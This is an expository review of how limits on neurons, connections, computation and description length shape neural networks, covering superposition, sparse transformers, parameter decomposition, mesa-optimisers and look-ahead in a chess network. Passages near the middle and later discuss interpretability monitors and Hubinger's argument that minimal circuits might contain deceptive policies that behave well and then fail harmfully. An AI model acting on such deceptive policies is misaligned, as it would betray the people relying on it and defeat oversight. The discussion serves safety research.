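The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for addition, but a single mechanism that received poorer information about animals could fail in the same way. GPT-4 got both right, but it could still have separate mechanisms, because a fractured mechanism can produce perfect output, as in the skull example. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the hypothesis as a claim about networks that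 match on observed data but differ when someone intervenes. One test in a language model would be to alter the neurons that add pencils and check whether the model's sums about ducks also change.

Han and colleagues' results are compatible with a good deal of fracture, in which a model learns the same skill more than once. Deciding which of two numbers is larger and which of two objects is heavier both involve a comparison. If a model uses different neurons for these tasks, it may be keeping separate skills apart, or it may have learned one skill twice. Either would produce the same low overlap score between the formal and physical domains.

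### Modules by design

Specialised neurons may also be unable to work without the rest of the network. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided layers of an image classifier into groups of neurons that competed to handle each image. The groups specialised whether one group or all of them were active during training. Only the groups that had trained with the others switched off could later do the layer's work alone.

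Some language models contain separate parts. In a *mixture of experts*, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. This saves computation, but the experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so almost any text uses most of them. An operator who wants only the model's mathematical ability still has to load the whole model.

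In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) got groups of experts to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code by adding one constraint. Their model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active for each token. During training, the experts for all the tokens in a document had to come from the same pool, whose size varied at random between documents. The researchers supplied no topic labels, but the groups still specialised because a document usually stays on one subject.

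They then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject and tested the model on questions about it. With a quarter of the experts, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard mixture of experts trained on the same data. With an eighth, it fell by 3 points, compared with 15. The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests.

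Both models had the same training data, number of parameters and number of active experts per token. Limiting the choice of experts for each document produced groups of experts that could work alone, but limiting the computation for each token did not. To predict the modules from a limit on active experts, we would therefore need to know whether the limit applies to single tokens or to whole documents.

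## How does limited space affect attempts to read a network's internals?

Even if we find the neurons that a language model uses for arithmetic, we still have to work out what they compute. This is harder because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation involves how networks store *features*, which are properties of the input, such as being written in French. A network represents each feature with a pattern of activity, called the feature's *direction*. In *superposition*, the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A shortage of space can therefore mix unrelated features in the same neurons, even though a shortage of connections or energy can separate different jobs into different parts of the network.

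### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network takes a list of feature values *x*, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. To read a feature, the network measures how far *h* points along that feature's direction and adds a constant from *b*. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

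If five features are equally common, equally important and rarely active, their directions in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. Neighbours are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading removes the two false positives but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, and the network offsets this by making the directions slightly longer.

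Overlap does more harm when two features are active together. If the first and third are both active, they read only 0.19 each, while the inactive second feature reads 0.62. Rare features are active together less often. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only 2.3% of the time, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

For inputs with one active feature of value 1, Elhage and colleagues write the error as

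Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²,

where *I* is a feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without ReLU, negative overlaps would add to the error too, and storing more features than there are dimensions would never be worthwhile.

### When sharing is worthwhile

In another experiment, the five features differed in importance. The network stored more of them as they became rarer.

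| How often each feature is active | What the network stores | Chance that two or more are active |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 20% of the time | The four most important, in two opposite pairs | 26% |
| 10% of the time | All five, in a pentagon | 8% |

We can calculate where the change happens in the simplest case, which has two features and one dimension. Suppose the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1, and each is active a fraction *p* of the time with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. Its mean error is then *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Or it can store the two in opposite directions, which works perfectly unless both are active and gives a mean error of *p*²(1 + *I*)/6. Sharing is better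 when

*p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*).

Two equally important features should share one dimension when each is active less than 57% of the time. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, they should share it only when each is active less than 16% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on many combinations of frequency and importance and found sharp boundaries of this kind between sharing and not sharing.

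The pentagon also changes abruptly. As one feature becomes rarer, the others spread into its space. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement is two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped altogether. But training often got stuck in an arrangement that was no longer the best, so even in two dimensions, knowing the best one was not always enough to predict what the network had learned.

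Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were partly a product of their simple setting. Real features are often correlated, so Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks arranged words by which ones tend to appear together, so that the overlap between words in the same passage strengthened the correct readings. We therefore need to know which features occur together, as well as how much space the network has, to predict how they overlap.

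### Superposition in language models

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, as the directions for intersections did in the Manhattan network. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this overlap helps explain why larger language models predict text better.

In one version of the toy model, some features are much more common than others. With *weak* superposition, the network stores only the most common features, so its error depends on how common the missing ones are. With *strong* superposition, it stores every feature, and the error comes from overlap. Directions spread evenly through *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. In 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. The error depends on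 the square of the overlap, so it falls in proportion to 1/*m*, unless a few features are vastly more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found strong superposition in the models' output layers and fitted the part of the loss that depends on width to 1/*m*^*α*. The theory predicts an *α* close to 1, and they found 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width cuts this part of the loss to about 53% of its previous value.

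The match supports Liu and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it. An earlier theory, in which a wider network averages out more noise, also predicts loss proportional to 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues say that theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task requires. Their own theory treats each token as a feature and leaves out the processing in the transformer's layers, which also contributes to the loss. They also do not explain why language models end up with strong superposition.

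Researchers could increase superposition in the toy model by reducing weight decay. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If this works, developers will have a reason to train models whose neurons are harder to read.

### Computing with overlapping features

Networks can also compute with features that overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were common, but many features when each was active 0.1% of the time.

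In theory, the savings in neurons can be very large. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, design a network that computes whether both features are present for every pair among *m* features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons it needs grows only as *m*^(2/3). For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, but *m*^(2/3) is 100. Computing with features is still more demanding than storing them. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the neurons and parameters a network needs to compute with them.

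An outside observer may be able to separate overlapping features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of doing this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Reading each feature with a fixed weighted sum works for every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. Searching for the smallest set of features that explains the layer's activity needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

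Both methods require knowing the directions, which nobody knows for a trained network. Researchers often estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a few directions at a time. However, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Polysemantic neurons don't prove crowding either, because two neurons can both respond to each of two features even when the features are stored at right angles, with no overlap. This happens if the features' directions lie at 45° to the neurons' axes.

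The connections between features are hard to read for a similar reason. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes connections in a trained transformer that are only by-products of overlap and make the model's predictions worse. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so a researcher who looks only at the strongest ones can miss important mechanisms and pick out accidental ones.

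### Limiting connections instead

If crowding makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to give a network many neurons but few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept across many neurons.

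The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze every other part of the network at its average activity. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a *dense* network, one with almost no zero weights.

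The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (neurons or other channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only 9 of these take part in the task.

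The researchers used another circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The network did close too few brackets on long lists. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism.

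Limiting connections did not reduce accuracy in the small networks of Clune and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the connections can go in more places.

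But Gao and colleagues could not keep the networks easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that this is still difficult and that sparse training still takes much more computation. Later work has looked more closely at networks of sizes researchers can already train. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks have a clear meaning on their own, unlike the weights in dense networks.

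Limits on neurons and limits on connections have opposite effects on how readable a network is. Which limit matters more depends partly on hardware, which multiplies dense matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones. Elhage and colleagues argue that the basic constraint on a network is computation, not the number of neurons. If inactive neurons used no computation, a network could give each feature its own neuron with little extra processing and would probably not benefit from superposition. They therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which leave most of their neurons idle for each token.

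### Looking for the shortest description

*Parameter decomposition* is a way to read existing networks by splitting their parameters into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of parts that gives the shortest total description of its behaviour on each input. A good split shortens the description because we need to describe only a few simple parts for each input, whereas treating the whole network as one part would mean describing every parameter each time.

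The parts must meet four conditions:

- They add up to the original parameters.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) checks the last condition by removing parts at random. In toy networks with known mechanisms, its method identified those mechanisms better than an earlier method did. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the check stricter by searching for the removals that do the most damage, and applies the new method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

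Each part in their decomposition detects one direction of activity and writes to one other direction. The method allowed for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and it needed an average of 205 per token. Each part takes at most 3,840 numbers to specify, so 205 parts take at most about 790,000, less than 3% of the 28 million decomposed parameters.

This short description is only approximate. When the model ran on just the parts marked as necessary, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A long enough search for damaging removals also made the decomposition fail completely.

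There is nevertheless some evidence that the parts reflect the network's own structure. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing from half to four times as many parts, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Two rival methods used nearly all the parts they were given, which suggests that they split features more finely when given more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the new method to find a pair of parts that directs attention to the most recent tokens through several attention heads at once, so studying one head at a time would reveal only a fragment of this mechanism.

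### An explanation that was too simple

When the model reads "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 59% as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest parts that could produce this answer on their own and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rises to 90%.

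The six parts do better than the whole model, which is a warning sign that the explanation may be incomplete. When the researchers switched some of the supposedly unneeded parts back on, in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.05%. An explanation that did much better on this test needed 150 parts. Many of the extra parts probably suppress other possible answers. Gao and colleagues may have left similar parts out of their small circuits, since they tested the circuits by freezing everything else at its average, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test.

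The parts do not always match human concepts either. One of the six is active for female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them apparently scientific. A short description may well include such a part if it saves space. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Specialised neurons can be just as hard to read. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, because they interfered little with each other when they overlapped. A language model seldom uses features for long division and French verbs at the same time, so it could store them in the same neurons with little interference. This would fit Han and colleagues' finding that different domains share many of their less important neurons. Features within a domain can overlap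 too, so we may know that a group of neurons handles arithmetic without knowing how those neurons add numbers.

These difficulties matter for safety because Elhage and colleagues hoped to list all of a model's features to check that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A monitor that watches a single direction can raise false alarms, just as the second feature in the pentagon read 0.62 when it was absent. Proving that a mechanism is absent is even harder because it requires accounting for everything the network might do.

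Gao and colleagues propose the narrower goal of training a sparse network to imitate a dense one only on important behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. They have tried a general version, using learned translations between the two networks' activity. Changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense network much more likely to close a string with the other type. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

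## When is searching cheaper than following rules of thumb?

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found for closing strings and lists apply rules and don't compare plans. Search would have little benefit on such simple tasks. On harder tasks, one search procedure can handle many situations, but it needs a lot of computation for every decision. Rules work quickly but take up more space as the number of situations grows.

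### A size limit and a time limit

Suppose a system has to act well in 1,000 situations that each require a different plan. A rule for one situation takes 20 bits, so a full set takes 20,000. A planner takes 5,000 bits, including its world model. It looks six steps ahead with three options at each step, so it examines 3⁶ = 729 action sequences per decision, while following a rule takes only one look-up.

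A system with room for 10,000 bits can store the planner but not the rules, while one with time to examine only 30 sequences per decision is fast enough only if it uses the rules. A system under both limits can combine the two approaches. It can plan three steps ahead, which means examining 3³ = 27 sequences, and use the remaining 5,000 bits to store 250 rules for evaluating where each sequence leads.

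| System | Size (bits) | Sequences examined per decision | Within 10,000 bits? | Within 30 sequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20,000 | none | no | yes |
| Full planner | 5,000 | 729 | yes | no |
| Shallow planner with 250 rules | 10,000 | 27 | yes | yes |

The mixture performs well only if 250 rules are enough to judge the outcomes it reaches. With fewer than 250 situations, the rules take less space and time than the planner, so neither limit favours search. If one rule works everywhere, as in the grid city, it beats both the planner and the long list.

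### When training might produce a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a system that itself searches, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*. Picking good actions out of all the possible ones takes work. Training can do this work in advance by tuning rules, or the trained system can do it by planning when a situation arises. They measure the work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates.

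Suppose the environment contains *N* situations that each need their own policy, and training can supply *P* bits of work. Producing a system that can do *x* bits of search uses up *f*(*x*) of them. Training spreads the rest over the *N* situations, so each one gets a total of

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits. Tuning for one situation helps only there, whereas the ability to search helps in all of them. For example, let *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*².

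| Situations (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 10 situations, search adds almost nothing, and with 200, all the work of training should go into search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most important assumption is that no two situations share a policy. Many real situations do share one, so the effective *N* is much smaller than the number of situations. The formula also doesn't penalize running time, although they note that limited computation caps *x*.

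Their second argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a planner can be a shorter description of a complicated policy. Training could therefore produce a planner even for a single task. Suppose a system has to get through one long maze with two ways forward at each junction. Storing the route takes one bit per junction, so a 5,000-bit program that can solve any maze is shorter than the route once the route passes more than 5,000 junctions. If training favoured the shorter program, the system would have a general ability to plan even though it had only ever needed one route.

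A penalty on running time favours rules of thumb over search, because good rules can be worked out in advance during training. Memory weakens this effect because a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. A small network has to compress its policy, which may favour search, but a large one can represent more kinds of program, including planners that would not fit in the small one.

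A time penalty could also change what a planner aims at. Evolution gave people desires for food and company, which they can act on quickly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that a time penalty makes planners less likely to develop, but makes any that do develop more likely to pursue a substitute goal that is quicker to act on than the one training rewards.

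They point to chess and Go as tasks where search seems necessary, since the best programs of 2019 had search built in. They thought a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it to play chess well. However, *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a transformer that learned from a chess engine's ratings of moves and plays well without running a search during a game. The engine had already done the searching, and training stored much of the benefit in the network's parameters.

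### Storing the results of past searches

Storing the results of computation for later use is called *amortisation*. Suppose each of the 1,000 situations comes up ten times. A planner that starts afresh each time examines 7.29 million sequences. One that stores its answers examines 729,000 and makes 9,000 look-ups, which is about a tenth of the work. But the second planner needs another 20,000 bits to hold the answers, and storing them saves no computation if no situation comes up twice.

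Sunehag defines the value of stored information by changing one component, such as a chess program's endgame table, and keeping everything else the same. The component's value on a task is how much it reduces the minimum work needed to reach a given level of performance. Sunehag counts the work of building the table separately.

Information given at the time of the decision can also reduce the work needed. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program looks for the only correct string of *n* bits by testing candidates in order. A hint that gives the first *k* bits leaves at most 2^(*n*−*k*) candidates. For *n* = 20, the program may need 1,048,576 tests with no hint, 1,024 with a 10-bit hint and one with a 20-bit hint. Sunehag uses the term *work-bounded complexity* for the shortest input that lets a system succeed within a given amount of work. A rule that guides search works like a hint. If it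 determines the first of the planner's six moves, it provides about 1.6 bits of information and cuts the search from 729 sequences to 243.

To decide which program is worth keeping, Sunehag considers a cost of the form

*W*(*z*) + *γ*|*z*|,

where *W*(*z*) is the total work on a fixed list of tasks when the system uses program *z*, |*z*| is the program's length and *γ* is the price of storage. Suppose that storing one bit costs as much as examining 1,000 sequences, and that a look-up costs as much as examining one. Over *D* decisions, the planner then costs 729*D* + 5,000,000 and the rules cost *D* + 20,000,000. The planner is cheaper for up to about 20,600 decisions, and the rules are cheaper after that. So two systems with the same task and the same prices should differ in structure if one of them will make many more decisions.

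This comparison leaves out programs that are both short and fast. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps the remainder after division by two. Simulating 1,024 steps to find the final value of one cell takes 524,800 updates. When the number of steps is a power of two, however, the intermediate values cancel, so the program can get the same answer by adding two of the starting values and keeping the remainder. This shortcut stores no past cases and compares no alternatives. But discovering it also takes work, and a learner that never discovers it has to choose among methods that use more memory or computation.

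Sunehag applies these ideas to *work-bounded agents*. An older ideal, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the policy with the highest expected reward, ignoring the computation this would take. A work-bounded agent runs on a fixed machine with a limited budget, and reading observations, choosing what to compute and storing results all count as work. Such an agent should build a table, a learned evaluator or a better program if its later use is worth the work of building and maintaining it. This extends bounded optimality to agents that prepare for their own future tasks, but it doesn't predict which of these resources they will build. That depends on how often the tasks recur, and a program that saves work on past tasks may not save any on new ones.

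### A habit network and a control network

A penalty on description length can also divide one policy between two mechanisms. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained pairs of networks that had the same size and wiring and received the same inputs. One network proposes a default policy, *π*₀, and the other can override it to produce the final policy, *π*. Training maximises

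E[*R*] − *λ*[*L*(*π*₀) + *L*(*π* | *π*₀)],

where *R* is the reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *L*(*π*₀) is the complexity of the default network, which the researchers limit by adding noise to its connections so that they carry less information. *L*(*π* | *π*₀) is the number of bits needed to describe how the final policy departs from the default.

Suppose 90% of trips go to a usual destination, and the default policy chooses it 90% of the time. A trip there adds log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and a trip elsewhere adds log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. The average is about 0.47 bits per trip, compared with 1 bit for a default that picks between the two destinations at random. A default that also took account of the current goal would never need to be overridden, but it would have to be more complex.

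In a navigation task of this kind, the default network learned to ignore the signal that gave the current goal, and only the control network represented it. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent went to the more frequent destination regardless of the signal. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex similarly tend to fall back on familiar routes. Agents trained with the penalty also learned new tasks from the same domain faster than agents trained without it.

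In the two-step task that psychologists use to study planning and habit, the control network behaved as if it took the structure of the task into account, while the default network tended to repeat whatever had brought a reward. But over much of the range of settings tested, the agent's behaviour fell between these two patterns, as people's often does.

The experiments show that two identical networks can learn different roles when only one is penalized for complexity. They don't show that limited resources create two systems, because the researchers built in both networks. The arrangement doesn't save running time, since both networks run at every step. The control network's behaviour is also only weak evidence that it searches, because sophisticated habits can look like planning.

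A limit on description length can favour either habits or a planner, depending on how varied the task is. In the example above, the planner becomes the shorter program only when there are more than 250 situations. The tasks behind these results had very few situations, so habits were shorter. This would explain why the penalty on complexity produced habits here, even though the argument about compression seems to predict a planner.

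### Can the smallest circuit contain an unwanted optimiser?

If a planner takes more computation than a direct solution, limiting computation might prevent a planner with its own goals from developing. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano turns this idea into a mathematical problem by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a *daemon*, a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal.

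A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates in which each gate works once per input. Its size therefore measures total computation more than description length. A short program can examine 729 sequences by repeating the same few instructions. If examining one sequence takes 100 gates, a circuit that examines all 729 in the same way needs 72,900.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit is never a daemon. If a circuit reasons about whether solving the problem serves its goal and always concludes that it does, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from the conclusion. He was much more worried about selecting for short programs, which doesn't limit how much they compute. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured more broadly that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser of any kind.

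Nobody has proved either claim. Christiano points out that "daemon" has no precise definition yet. The obvious proof would show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But a circuit can be so thoroughly scrambled, as in cryptography, that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to establish this without an efficient way to construct it.

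Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives a conditional argument for the opposite answer. The smallest circuit that handles a large set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these training examples", might contain a learning procedure that finds a policy for each task and then runs it. Hubinger combines all the tasks into a single task that starts in one of them at random, and the same circuit is also the smallest for this combined task. If the learning procedure finds a deceptive policy for at least one of the original tasks, meaning one that performs well for a while and then fails in a harmful way, then the smallest circuit for the combined task is sometimes deceptive. A limit on circuit size applies to the learning procedure and the policies together, so it does not guarantee that each policy is the smallest one for its own task.

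Commenters on the post objected that the smallest circuit might not learn anything. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognises images directly, but such a program, if it exists, could be much smaller than one that learns. Hubinger replied that storing a separate answer for every task eventually takes more space than a learning procedure. He would be surprised, for example, if anything beat stepping downhill as a way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. One commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would fail for a large enough set of tasks, but still expected good heuristics to beat learning.

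Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception or the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. The converse is trivial, so the result links two open problems without solving either. Nobody has shown that there is a natural set of tasks for which the smallest circuit learns a deceptive policy. Some researchers hope to combine limits on running time and description length instead, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) defends penalising both together.

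### Does gradient descent find the cheapest solution?

These arguments compare finished programs. Most training uses gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error, so a planner has to be reachable through such steps as well as efficient. Hubinger and colleagues point out that each parameter changes in the direction that helps given the current values of all the others. A mechanism useful on its own should therefore develop before one that needs several other parts to be in place. A planner needs a way to generate options, predict their results and compare them, and one of these parts alone may not improve performance. But the parts need not all develop at once. A world model is useful for prediction even without the rest of a planner, and looking one step ahead can help before the network is able to look two steps ahead.

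Ordinary training may not favor a planner for being compact, either. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that search uses computation and memory inefficiently. A modern network does a fixed amount of computation per output, and training doesn't push it strongly toward a short description. In the first example, a network with room for 20,000 bits and time to try only 30 sequences would do best with the full set of rules.

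An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, adds that a planner may not be compact inside a network. Search repeats the same operations on one candidate after another. A computer program can do this with a short loop, but a transformer uses each layer's weights only once in producing an output, so it would need a separate copy of the evaluation at each stage. The essay argues that genes suit loops much better because the structures they build, such as neurons, can act repeatedly over a lifetime. Its author briefly thought that another paper had refuted this argument, because it found a form of gradient descent operating inside simplified one-layer transformers, but later decided that those transformers and their training problems were too unusual to settle the matter.

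The argument about loops applies less to a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model applies the same weights repeatedly and can consider several courses of action in turn. The argument does not apply to recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every time step.

Evolution may also favour general mechanisms because the genome describes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this pressures evolution to compress the brain's structure. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it doesn't face this pressure.

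Another argument is that evolution favours general abilities more than gradient descent does, but the difference is smaller than it seems because training averages over many examples. A mutation spreads if it raises an animal's success over a whole lifetime, so a general ability to learn gains an advantage every time the animal uses it. Gradient descent reduces the error on particular examples, which may favour many narrow circuits over one general one. But suppose one small change reduces the error by 10 units on one of a hundred types of example, while another reduces it by 1 unit on all hundred. The average reduction is 0.1 for the narrow change and 1 for the general one, so gradient descent favours the general one too. The argument is strongest for mechanisms that bring no benefit until they are nearly complete.

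There are other reasons to doubt the contrast between evolution and gradient descent. Under simplifying assumptions, repeated selection on small mutations amounts to taking approximate gradient steps. Gradient descent also changes many parameters at once, which could help it build parts that depend on each other. And evolution has mostly produced animals with fairly narrow abilities, so one very general species is weak evidence about what it tends to produce. However, a network that already has narrow circuits may keep them, because removing one raises the error until another part of the network can do the same thing.

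In the trained skull network, gradient descent settled on a disorderly solution even though an orderly one fits in the same space. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the disorder comes more from the fixed objective than from gradient descent itself, and think gradient descent might produce less of it if training rewarded novelty.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent and the fixed objective, but trained a second network to compress and rebuild the main network's internal activity, and penalised the main network when this was difficult. With the penalty, the internal patterns of a network that drew a butterfly followed the butterfly's regularities better, although the picture was nearly identical.

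They also tried the penalty on transformers that learned division modulo 97. A typical network with weight decay answered its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to learn the general rule. The best version of the new penalty, combined with weight decay, cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the work of training the second network. The choice of penalties therefore heavily affects what gradient descent finds and how soon. But this penalty rewards regular activity of any kind, and neither drawing a butterfly nor dividing numbers requires a plan, so these experiments do not show whether a similar penalty would lead a network to search.

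## Have planners or rules of thumb been found inside trained networks?

Theories about efficiency don't show what training produces, so researchers have looked inside trained networks. They often begin by checking whether they can predict a network's future actions from its current activity. Being able to do so is not enough to show planning, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

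### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-coded search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search procedure. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes in a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. On its own, it is rated over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

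The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not. Each puzzle has one best line of play: a first move, the opponent's reply and a third move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before it chooses the first.

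To test this, they changed a small detail of each board that affected which move was best. They then copied the network's activity on the altered board into its run on the original board, for one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move would land, was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

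They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

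Search requires comparing alternatives, not just looking ahead along one line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

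### When a rule overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

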